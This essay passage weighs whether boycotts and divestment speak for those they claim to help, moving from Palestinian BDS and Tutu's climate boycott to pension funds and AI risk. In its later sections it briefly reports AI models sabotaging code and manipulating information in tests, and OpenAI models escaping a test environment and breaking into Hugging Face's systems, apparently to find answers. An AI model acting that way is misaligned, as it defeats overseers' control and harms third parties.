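The first of the 171 signatories listed is a council that coordinates the major political parties in the occupied territory. Others include the Palestinian General Federation of Trade Unions, unions of teachers and farmers, dozens of refugee committees, the Ramallah chamber of commerce and a dance troupe. The signatories claimed to represent refugees, Palestinians under occupation and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Some were groups in countries such as Canada and the United States. Like the Americans who signed with Lutuli and King in 1962, they belonged to the public the appeal addressed.

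The Palestinian call had more organisations behind it from the start than any South African call. But while Lutuli, Naicker and Brown admitted in 1959 that the oppressed might be the first to suffer, the Palestinian text does not mention job losses or any other harm to Palestinians from the measures it calls for. It gives outsiders plenty of direction and some testimony, in its claim that all other international efforts had failed, but it is weak evidence that Palestinians consented to particular losses.

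The organisers also dealt with a problem COSATU had complained about in 1987, that workers in South Africa had no control over sanctions campaigns abroad. At a conference in Ramallah in November 2007, they created a national committee to coordinate the campaign. Its tasks include drawing up strategies in line with the call, according to USACBI's *The Boycott, Divestment & Sanctions Campaign National Committee (BNC)* (2009). Supporters who are unsure what Palestinians want can ask this standing committee.

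Many supporters treat the call as binding. In 2009 a group of Palestinian and Jewish citizens of Israel endorsed it "as it is" (Scottish PSC's *Palestinians, Jews, citizens of Israel, join the Palestinian United Call for BDS* (2009)). In 2010 the national committee described BDS as the most effective and "morally consistent" form of solidarity with Palestinians (Stop the Wall's *Palestinian BDS National Committee marks five years of boycotts, divestment and sanctions*). Treating the call as binding is close to Kolers's view of solidarity as deference. On that view, a supporter who doubts that the refugees' return is achievable may say so in private but should not campaign for a shorter list of demands.

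### Palestinians who disagree

The BDS Movement's *Palestinian BDS National Committee* attributes the call to a "broad consensus" in Palestinian civil society. But in December 2013 Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, told reporters in South Africa that Palestinians did not support a boycott of Israel. He wanted a boycott only of products from Israeli settlements in the occupied territory. Abbas led Fatah, a party on the council listed first among the call's signatories.

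Unlike any of the South Africans who had called for sanctions, Abbas had won an election, but that was nearly nine years earlier and his four-year term had run out. Refugees abroad and Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom the call's signatories claimed to represent, had not been able to vote for him. He also had to deal with Israel every day over taxes, security and permits, which gave him reason to be cautious. His critics can treat that as a conflict of interest, and his defenders can say that he knew better than a refugee committee in Syria what harm a boycott would do.

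An outsider can act without deciding whether Abbas or the signatories represent Palestinians. Both wanted people to refuse settlement goods, so a shopper who boycotted only those goods was acting on a request from both. Not everyone affected agreed. SodaStream, an Israeli maker of drinks machines, closed its factory in a West Bank settlement in 2015 and moved production to southern Israel. Several hundred Palestinians lost their jobs. Campaigners claimed a victory, but the company denied that the boycott was the reason for the move. Some of the workers said publicly that they had wanted the factory to stay.

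The trade union federation had signed the call, but union leaders can favour more pressure than their members do, as Schlemmer's survey suggested in South Africa. Before October 2023, well over 100,000 Palestinians worked in Israel and the settlements, usually for much higher wages than they could earn at home. Israel barred most of them after Hamas attacked it that month. A prewar poll of these workers would be a poor guide to what they would accept now, since most have already lost the wages a boycott might have threatened.

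### The comparison with apartheid

The Israeli government and many others reject the comparison with South Africa. They point out that Arab citizens of Israel can vote and have sat in Parliament and on the Supreme Court, whereas Africans could not vote for Parliament under apartheid. They see the occupation as part of a conflict between two nations, in which Israel must defend itself against armed attack. They also say that the return of all the refugees would end the Jewish majority in Israel, so they regard the third demand as a call to end the Jewish state.

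Supporters of the call point to the West Bank, where Palestinians live under military law and cannot vote for the government that controls much of their lives, while Israeli settlers live under civilian law and can vote in its elections. Human Rights Watch in 2021 and Amnesty International in 2022 both concluded that Israel was committing the crime of apartheid. The definition of that crime in international law does not require a close resemblance to South Africa. Supporters also reply that refugees keep their right to return home even if their return would change who is in the majority.

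The signatories did not need the comparison with South Africa to make their call. If Palestinians are entitled to ask for help against military occupation, that right does not depend on what the occupation should be called. The comparison matters more to the argument that boycotts will work because they worked in South Africa. Israel's economy depends far less on Palestinian workers than South Africa's did on Black workers, so outside pressure would have to achieve more on its own.

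### Tutu's climate boycott

In *We Need an Apartheid-style Boycott to Save the Planet*, Tutu (2014) asked people of conscience to break their ties with companies "financing the injustice of climate change". He was writing in April, while the United States debated the Keystone XL pipeline, which would carry oil from Canada to the Gulf of Mexico. He wanted universities and city governments to cut their ties with the fossil fuel industry, and suggested boycotting sports teams and media programmes that it sponsored. He also proposed health warnings on energy companies' advertisements, and said people should reward sustainable energy companies by using their products. Tutu doubted that campaigners could bankrupt the fossil fuel industry but thought they could reduce its political power.

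Tutu recalled that South Africans, "supported by our friends overseas", had used boycotts to put economic and moral pressure on an unjust state. In the 1980s he had belonged to the oppressed group and addressed people outside it, but in 2014 he was writing about climate change, which threatened his readers as well as him. If the pipeline affected only Canada and the United States, he wrote, "we could say good luck to them", but it would affect the whole world. He therefore justified interfering by his own stake in the outcome, and since his readers shared that stake, they did not need his invitation to act.

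Tutu wrote of companies that "undermine our future" and of a duty, which he traced to the Garden of Eden, to look after creation. He did not explicitly mention future generations or claim to speak for them, but his argument covers them because much of the harm from carbon emitted in 2014 will fall on people born long afterwards.

A car worker in Port Elizabeth stood both to lose from sanctions and to gain from the end of apartheid. If the world stops using coal and oil, the people who lose most will be miners, oil workers and families who depend on cheap fuel, while many of the people who gain are not yet alive. Even if the unborn could sign an appeal, they could not consent to a miner's loss of wages, any more than Tutu could consent to Evalina Diko's. They also cannot testify about whether boycotts work or give campaigners direction. A spokesman can still remind the living that the unborn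 have interests too.

### Islanders and schoolchildren

Climate campaigners also looked for callers who could speak from their own position. In 2015 Anote Tong, the president of Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific islands, asked world leaders for a moratorium on new coal mines. Voters had elected him three times, and rising seas threatened their land. He therefore did well on the four tests of a speaker that COSATU had done best on, but only as a speaker for about 100,000 people. Most of the world's coal miners lived elsewhere and had never been able to vote for or against him.

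Schoolchildren also had an obvious stake, since a 16-year-old striker in 2019 could live to the end of the century. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish 15-year-old, began her school strike in August 2018, and more than a million pupils joined a day of strikes the following March. Most were too young to vote, so Montanaro's case for self-appointed representatives applied to them. But other teenagers did not strike, and some of them had parents who worked in coal mines or on oil rigs.

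Neither Tong nor the strikers could speak for people born in 2150 as members of that group. An islander can tell Tong that he has misjudged what the islands need, and Palestinians could contradict Abbas, but people who do not yet exist cannot correct anyone who claims to speak for them. Governments and campaigners have tried to represent future generations through official guardians and lawsuits.

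The people whom climate action will hurt first can speak for themselves, and many already have organisations. Trade unions have pressed for a "just transition", meaning retraining, new jobs and support for workers whose industries close. Governments mentioned it in the preamble to the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Like COSATU's demand that departing companies negotiate with it, this demand came from people whose jobs were at stake.

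## Whether the paternalism objection arises for AI risk

Rising seas already threaten identifiable people, such as the islanders of Kiribati, but the disaster that some AI researchers fear most has not happened and might affect everyone. Suppose the trustees of a teachers' pension fund are thinking of selling the fund's shares in a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) because the technology might cause mass harm. No organisation of victims has asked them to sell. A critic could ask whether the trustees are deciding for other people, as critics of apartheid divestment asked in the 1980s.

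New York City faced something similar in October 2026, when its comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to delay its stock market listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Levine oversees the pension funds of the city's workers, teachers, police and firefighters. The funds had about $7 million in Anthropic, or roughly $9 for each of the 750,000 people whose retirement they pay for. They would own more after a listing whether or not anyone chose to buy, because they track a share index that Anthropic would join, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. The Random Archivist, a commentary newsletter, later reported in *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*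 that the company had gone public.

Levine asked the company to wait and did not announce a sale. Trustees who sold would go further, and would need to know whose interests they were sacrificing and for whose benefit.

### Who pays and who is protected

The paternalism objection had force in South Africa because Black South Africans would bear most of the losses and receive most of the gains. In the AI case, the people who would bear the losses overlap much less with those who would gain.

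| | Selling shares in Ford, 1985 | Selling shares in an AI developer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pay? | Mainly Black workers | Savers, users, and people who would have gained from AI, such as patients |
| Who is protected? | Black South Africans | Everyone alive, and people not yet born |
| Are they the same people? | Mostly | Only in part: patients are protected too, but so are billions of others |
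| Could anyone ask them? | Yes, but they risked prison if they said yes | The living, yes; the unborn, no |

As with apartheid divestment, one fund's sale would barely affect the company, so patients and users would lose something only if a much larger campaign, or a government, slowed the technology down.

Savers could lose money sooner. Divesting from South Africa cost funds little, but large companies tied to AI now make up more than a third of the S&P 500's value, according to Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*. Funds that held fewer of these shares in recent years to spread risk fell behind the market. Dropping a single developer would cost the teachers little, but also dropping the chipmakers and cloud companies might noticeably reduce their pensions.

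A retired teacher is also one of the people the sale of AI shares is meant to protect. If the trustees reduce her pension for her own safety without asking her, they are being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. They can easily avoid this because they can contact their members, either to survey them or to let them choose a second fund without AI shares.

Trustees who sold AI investments because they feared for their members' lives would get little help from regulators. In October 2026 the British pensions regulator told trustees to test how their investments would fare if AI disappointed investors, if regulation tightened or if companies had overbuilt. These are all ways for savers to lose money. Arab 48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026) reports that the guidance was not an automatic instruction to sell.

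### Refusing a risk to oneself

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI companies that release ever more capable systems to a taxi driver with a family in the back seat. A bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver, unlike the companies, at least asks first.

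A person who objects to a danger to herself is not being paternalistic. AI risk threatens everyone, including pension trustees. The Random Archivist makes such an objection: "I don't recall being consulted about any of this." In the 1980s an American trustee needed Tutu's appeal partly because apartheid was happening to somebody else, but a trustee who objects to AI risk needs no such appeal.

It is harder to say what would count as being consulted. Häggström considers extending a patient's right to refuse treatment to technologies that affect everyone. He notes that if each of eight billion people had a veto, one refusal would stop any large project, and much of the technical progress that has made people richer would never have happened. But without a veto, some people bear the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk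 is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

No institution could currently hold that vote, so in practice the standard would prohibit superintelligence for a long time. The standard also applies to Häggström's own side, since no majority of the world has agreed to delay AI. He could reply that delay leaves people with dangers they already had, whereas building superintelligence adds a new one. That is a good reply to people in good health, but a weaker one to sick people whom superintelligence might help.

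Häggström also accuses some advocates of faster AI development of paternalism. They might say that ordinary people are confused about what they want, and that a very long life would be worth a high risk of death whether or not people think so. Building superintelligence on those grounds would be more clearly paternalistic than selling shares. Companies can answer that hundreds of millions of people use their products willingly, but those customers have not accepted a risk on their neighbours' behalf.

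### Patients who would take the chance

Now suppose one passenger in the taxi is having a heart attack, and the five minutes may determine whether he lives. He wants the driver to jump.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, has written the most detailed case for people in this position. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

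His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is *x*, launching it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to a third.

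The model also averages over everybody. Critics of the paper point out that a deal in which 3 per cent of people live for 1,400 years and the other 97 per cent die today averages 42 years, which also beats 40, yet hardly anyone would accept it. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader added that the calculation leaves out other things people want, such as for the world not to end.

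In Bostrom's more detailed models, some delay is often best because safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger starts very high and research is slow. In many cases he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He warns that a clumsy pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work into secret military programmes. His paper could therefore lend some support to a campaign for a short, well-timed pause.

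Even a short pause would not affect everyone equally. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. At least if people consider only their own prospects, these groups should prefer an earlier launch than healthy people with comfortable lives should. A dying patient could make the same objection to pension trustees who want AI to slow down that Thatcher made to well-paid campaigners for sanctions.

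Whether the trustees are being paternalistic depends on why they want to delay the patient's cure. If they say the AI might kill him, he can answer that he will be dead within a year anyway and would rather take the chance. They would then be overriding his judgement about his own life. If they say it might kill them and their children, his willingness to take the risk does not settle whether they should delay it. Unlike heart surgery, which endangers only the patient, a superintelligence that went wrong would kill other people too.

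He can still say that it is unfair for him to die so that others may be safer. The forum essay *The standard case for delaying AI* makes this complaint on behalf of everyone alive today, who might lose life-saving medicine to slightly reduce the chance of a takeover. The argument would be much weaker if the reduction were large.

The size of the risk matters because people accept some danger for the sake of the sick. An ambulance may drive through a red light, although it might hit a pedestrian, but it may not drive along a crowded pavement. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in an hour and ten minutes, though he distrusts such sums when the probability is tiny. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected deaths rise to 800 million, or about 13 years of deaths at the rate Bostrom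 uses. This comparison overstates the case for speed, since no AI would prevent every death from its first day, and it leaves out people not yet born. Even so, someone who puts the risk at one in a million will disagree with someone who puts it at one in ten about what the patient deserves.

Campaigners can reduce the unfairness. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce medical breakthroughs without anyone deploying a superintelligence, so trustees could keep their shares in companies that design drugs and sell only those in companies racing to build the most general systems. The church investors made a similar distinction in 1985 when they singled out sales to the South African government.

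### People not yet born

The trustees cannot be paternalistic towards people who will be born in 2150, because paternalism overrides or ignores what someone wants, and these people do not yet want anything. For the same reason, they cannot consent. They would probably rather inherit a world free from an AI that nobody can control, but even a trustee who feels sure of this is guessing at what they will value and does not have their agreement.

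Parfit's non-identity problem makes even the guess harder to state. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit described a technician who lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The technician has harmed them, because the same people would have been born if he had checked it. A large policy, however, changes who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a responsible environmental policy will very probably lead to different people being born than a reckless one would. The same applies to AI. Suppose that rapid development leaves the people of 2200 under machines they cannot control, but with lives still worth living. None of them could say that slower development would have been better for them, since they would never have been born.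 In reply, the philosopher Ernest Partridge argues in *The Future* that we can deal with future generations only as a class, through features that all human beings share. Parfit's own later answer, in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), was that a choice can be wrong although it is worse for no one. On either view, the trustees may care how well people live in 2200, whoever they are, but they cannot say that they act for particular people who would otherwise have been worse off.

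If AI killed everyone, the people of 2200 would never exist, so they could not complain. To count their absence as a loss, the trustees must believe that it is good for more people to live, which many philosophers doubt. The case for protecting people who are already alive does not depend on that belief. Häggström is sympathetic to concern for the far future but now considers it an impractical detour when arguing about AI.

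Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren argued in *Political Representation for Future Generations* (1983) that people who do not yet exist could still have representatives in government. Those people could not instruct or dismiss their representative, so she would have to look after their interests as a guardian looks after a baby's. Whatever people in 2150 enjoy or believe, they will want to be healthy and able to change the institutions they inherit, so a guardian could confidently oppose handing irreversible control to an AI. She could be much less confident about a five-year pause in AI development, because future people might gain from safer AI or lose from cures that arrived later, and she could not ask them which mattered more.

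### Testimony about a harm nobody has seen

The people who called for sanctions could describe apartheid from experience. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and nobody would survive an extinction to describe it. The closest evidence comes from tests, reported by CNA, in which AI models have sabotaged code, helped with fraud and manipulated information. These tests show that AI models have some dangerous abilities, but not how likely those abilities are to cause a catastrophe.

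Experts disagree widely about that. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on which modern AI relies, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders used that figure in November 2026 to argue for restrictions (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned the same month that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Anthropic reportedly told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity (Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*).

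On the other side, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) questions the unstated assumptions behind such scenarios. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch takes the risks of powerful AI seriously, including long-term ones, but its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that talk of superintelligence rests on weak analysis and hinders effective AI governance. These critics challenge the reasoning behind the high estimates but do not offer a low estimate of their own.

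Experts disagree on who could be harmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, includes comments on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. One specialist called the chance of current methods creating such systems "exceedingly low", while another thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

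An insider's warning has some of the value that FOSATU's report on employers had in 1984, since Wang sees systems before the public does. But Wang is making a prediction, whereas FOSATU described what managers had already done. His motives are also harder to judge. A company gains nothing obvious by admitting that its product may be lethal, which makes the admission more believable, but the warning also advertises the product's power. Lawyers also encourage companies to mention every imaginable risk in a prospectus.

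When estimates differ this much, the result may depend on who has to prove their case. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. Bostrom's patient would reply that people also die when drug regulators are slow. The comparison still favours Häggström, because a bad drug harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it.

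Expertise also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction for the benefits of AI. That limit reflects his own values, and another person may reasonably reject it. Häggström adds that the limit cannot apply to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

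### Direction when everyone is affected

No group can make the claim about AI that Biko made for the Black students in 1968, that it alone is affected. AI affects engineers, patients and pension trustees, so none of them can tell the others to stay out of the decision, and the trustees have no separate group to take instructions from.

Kolers's rule of deferring to the worst-treated could unexpectedly favor developing AI sooner, because the worst-off may want that if Bostrom is right about who gains from speed. But Bostrom infers this from their interests without asking them, and he accepts that an old woman may prefer a slower launch because she has a grandchild. Someone who wants to defer to the world's poor on AI would first have to find out what they think.

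Governments can act without instructions from any particular group of victims. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe. If that is correct, trustees who lobby for regulation are asking the government to do its duty, and they can ask as ordinary citizens.

### A licence for anyone to speak

A critic could accept all this and still worry that it invites abuse. The call for sanctions at least limited what outsiders could claim, since the crowd at Umlazi could shout that Tutu did not represent them. People who are not yet born cannot object. If trustees may act on their behalf without asking, so may anyone else, and a person who wants power over the living can always say that future generations require it.

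People already use the distant future to support opposite policies. Many who want to delay AI argue that extinction would prevent a vast number of human lives. *The standard case for delaying AI* replies that AI systems might continue civilisation after us, and that their welfare would also count. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* quotes the critic Émile Torres, who says that some thinkers would welcome the replacement of humanity by a superior species living in computer simulations. No one from that future can correct either those who invoke it to preserve humanity or those who could accept humanity's replacement.

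Political theorists have looked for other checks on representatives. An article on Philosophy News accepts that future people cannot authorise anyone or hold anyone to account, and reports a suggestion that an audience, such as a court, could recognise a representative instead. A court that hears both sides and gives reasons would be a better check than applause. But an audience can also recognise the wrong person, as Reagan did when he recognised Buthelezi as the leader of all the Zulus.

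Another response is to give the far future less weight. The forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument* points out that voters and patients rarely consider effects billions of years away, because nobody can predict them. Ignoring effects that distant is sensible, but it is less sensible to ignore effects in 2150, when people will live with whatever control over AI we have kept or given up.

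The paternalism objection is sound against anyone who claims the authority of future people, because nobody has that authority and so nobody can use it to overrule a living patient. It is weaker against someone who only describes what future people will need. An engineer who says that a waste tank will leak in two hundred years is not claiming a mandate, and other engineers can check the claim by inspecting the tank. Trustees who say that advanced AI may escape human control are making the same kind of claim, although it is much harder to check.

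The critic also overstates how much the call for sanctions prevented paternalism. South Africans made several conflicting calls, and outsiders chose among them. AI companies have no call from future people to go faster either, so a rule that silenced the trustees for lacking a call from future people would also stop a company from saying that it acts for posterity.

The trustees can also leave the unborn out of their argument. They can sell because they and their members might be killed, a reason any living person can dispute. Selling $7 million of shares would hardly affect other people, so the trustees need little permission. Stopping AI development for ten years might lead to the deaths of many patients. A government considering this should first put the question to voters, including those who are too ill to wait.

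## Who could speak for those at risk from AI

Campaigners who hoped to slow the whole AI industry would need to tell critics who had asked for this, whereas a fund selling a few shares would not. Many people have made public appeals about AI, and the four tests applied to Tutu and COSATU (authority, answerability, a share of the cost, and acceptance by the group) can also be applied to these speakers. Investors also need to know whether the speaker has asked them to withdraw. For example, an illustrator who wants Google to pay for the drawings it trained on has not asked anyone to sell Google shares.

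### People AI has already harmed

In late 2021 about three dozen Kenyans began labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train software to recognise such text. Time reported in January 2023 that their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, paid them less than $2 an hour. Sama ended the work early. One employee recalled managers saying they did not want to expose staff to such material again, and staff replying that the work fed their families. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. Sama said it ended the work for the workers' own good, but it had not asked them, and it may also have been worried about its reputation.

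In May 2023 more than 150 people who labelled data or moderated content for companies such as Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form a union. A year later 97 Kenyan workers wrote to President Biden, comparing their conditions to modern slavery and asking him to stop American technology companies from exploiting them. A union like this does well on the first four tests, because its members can vote on its policy and would lose work if the companies left. But the workers wanted better jobs, much like the 32 per cent of Schlemmer's factory workers who would accept American companies only if they paid and treated people well.

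Artists also want AI companies to license the work they train on. In October 2024 more than 10,000 musicians, writers and actors signed a statement against training AI on creative work without a licence. The following year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors who hope for licence fees have some interest in the companies staying in business.

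Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, which OpenAI disputes. They asked for damages and for safeguards such as age checks and parental controls. Nobody has a better right to speak about Adam's death, but a company could install every safeguard they asked for and still build a superintelligence. Trustees who cited the Raines as a reason to stop companies from building one would be using the parents' moral authority for a different cause.

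The same is true of people who live near data centres. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without permits to power a data centre near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood. The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue over the pollution. Switching to clean power or moving the data centre would address the residents' complaint without making the AI safer.

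Civilians in war zones come closer to the South African pattern, because companies are selling AI to armies those civilians fear. In April 2025 the Palestinian committee that coordinates the boycott of Israel made Microsoft a priority target, citing the Israeli army's use of the company's cloud and AI services. The committee asked people to stop buying Microsoft's games, and the 2005 call behind the boycott had already asked for divestment. An organised group was therefore asking outsiders to put economic pressure on a company partly because of AI. However, Palestinians disagree about boycotts, and the complaint concerns one army's use of the technology.

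Other people have spoken for civilians without such a request. LiFO's *Σάκοι νεκρών έξω από την OpenAI ενώ τα στελέχη της AI φοβούνται* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the American groups Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline left body bags outside OpenAI's offices, with a banner naming children who, the groups said, had died when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. The dead children could not authorise anyone to speak for them, but their parents could, and an investor would have to ask them before treating the protest as a request from Iranians.

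None of these groups has suffered the harm that people fear from losing control of AI. Opponents of nuclear weapons have the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who experienced on a smaller scale what a nuclear war would do to everyone and can describe it. They also have a divestment campaign. The book chapter *Financing Our Final Hour* explains that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons borrowed its approach from the fossil fuel movement and has published annual reports since 2013 on who finances nuclear weapons makers.

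The closest equivalent to such a survivor in AI is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face can testify that AI systems have acted outside their developer's control, but it lost far less than the people of Hiroshima did, and it belongs to the AI industry.

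### What the public says

If AI threatens everyone, the obvious people to ask are everyone. Pollsters have started to, mostly in rich countries.

- Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.
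- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation.
- YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another campaign group. Sixty per cent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

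Polls by a neutral firm found these large majorities, as did polls that campaigners paid for. But Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so someone who cared only about data security would have chosen the rules. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who wanted a delay with people who wanted a permanent ban, just as Orkin had combined conditional and unconditional supporters of disinvestment.

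The questions also left out the harm that delay could do. Gallup told respondents that AI might develop more slowly, which is no loss to a person who doesn't care how fast it develops, but not that a new cancer drug might arrive five years later. When Orkin mentioned job losses in 1987, about 40 per cent of the people who had supported sanctions apparently changed their minds, and mentioning delayed medicines could have a similar effect on support for slowing AI.

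General dislike of AI is even weaker evidence. LiFO reported in July 2026 that only 26 per cent of respondents in an NBC News poll had a positive view of AI, but people can dislike an industry and still use it, as many do when they keep their savings in banks.

The American elections of November 2026 showed about as little about voters' views on AI as South Africa's 1994 election did about views on disinvestment. Democrats won back control of Congress and stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, but voters were also choosing a party on prices, immigration and much else. Unlike a poll, the elections did give some people the authority to make law.

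A citizens' assembly could consider harder questions. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, pay for experts on both sides and give the members time to argue before they vote. Belgium did this in 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends discussing AI policy in general and wrote recommendations for the European Union. An assembly on slowing AI could hear Bostrom's argument about the dying patient and Häggström's views, then decide how many years people should wait for new medicine in return for a given reduction in risk. It could also decide whether to recommend that pension funds divest.

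Its members would still number only 60, or a few hundred. They would know more than poll respondents, but what they learned might move their views away from those of the neighbours they represented. Those neighbours could not vote them out, or be sure that they themselves would have reached the same conclusion. Trustees could treat such a vote as good evidence of what informed people accept, but not as the public's consent.

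### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at publication and more than 1,200 within a day. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the head of AI safety at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone.

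The employees made one request, that the American government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN reported this as a call to slow AI down (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), which goes further than the statement itself. The blogger thezvi endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and pointed out that the employees wanted mechanisms ready for later use and were not yet asking for a change of pace. Their request is an earlier stage of appeal than Tutu's threat of January 1985, which at least set a deadline.

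Their employers did not object. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic said it was glad of the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Ford's head office would probably not have welcomed a similar letter from FOSATU. OpenAI and Anthropic may have approved because they share the employees' fears, or because the request required little sacrifice. A mechanism that slowed every company at once would also protect each of them from its rivals.

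Signing also did not mean that people agreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some added comments, including Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the statement, much as van Rensburg helped to bring about Lutuli's appeal. Even if their signatures were solicited, Achiam and Sawyer were free to refuse, and their doubts suggest that they thought about what they were signing.

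The employees are valuable witnesses. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him. Because he was reporting something he had measured, his comment is better evidence than a forecast of catastrophe.

The employees had no mandate. Each commented in a personal capacity, and 1,200 people are a small minority of those the companies employ.

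They also have a lot of money at stake. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, each of its co-founders was worth about $20 billion on paper, according to CBS News figures in Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. Amodei and at least four other co-founders had signed the July statement, so these five alone held about $100 billion. Critics can reasonably wonder whether people with such fortunes would press hard for a slowdown, and four months after they signed, their company was selling shares to the public. But if one of them asked investors to withdraw, the request would be unusually credible because it might cost him billions.

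### Scientists and celebrities

Some appeals came from people with less to lose. In October 2025 a group of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in", according to Fortune (2025). Supporters ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI.

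The second condition separates this appeal from Tutu's. He said that Black people had already accepted more suffering. The 2025 signatories demanded that the public agree before the technology went ahead, and did not claim to have that agreement themselves. Bengio added that the public should have "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future. Nobody elected Bengio, but a person needs no mandate to say that other people deserve a vote. The position would be harder to defend if a government kept the ban for decades without asking the public.

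Scientists returned to the subject when Anthropic sold its shares, in a sale that raised over $81 billion, more than any before it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, led a statement on the severe risks of the company's work, published the day before trading began. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. A mathematician's medal is little evidence of knowledge about AI risk, though such a long list impresses readers. The signatures of people who test these systems should count for more.

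### A comptroller and a pope

Mark Levine, the New York comptroller who asked Anthropic to postpone its listing, comes closer than any scientist to having a mandate over investments. New Yorkers elected him in 2025 and can vote him out. He told Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down, that a company should be just as prudent about when it sells shares. He also wrote that investors would have to assess the safety problems themselves, Daily Sabah reported.

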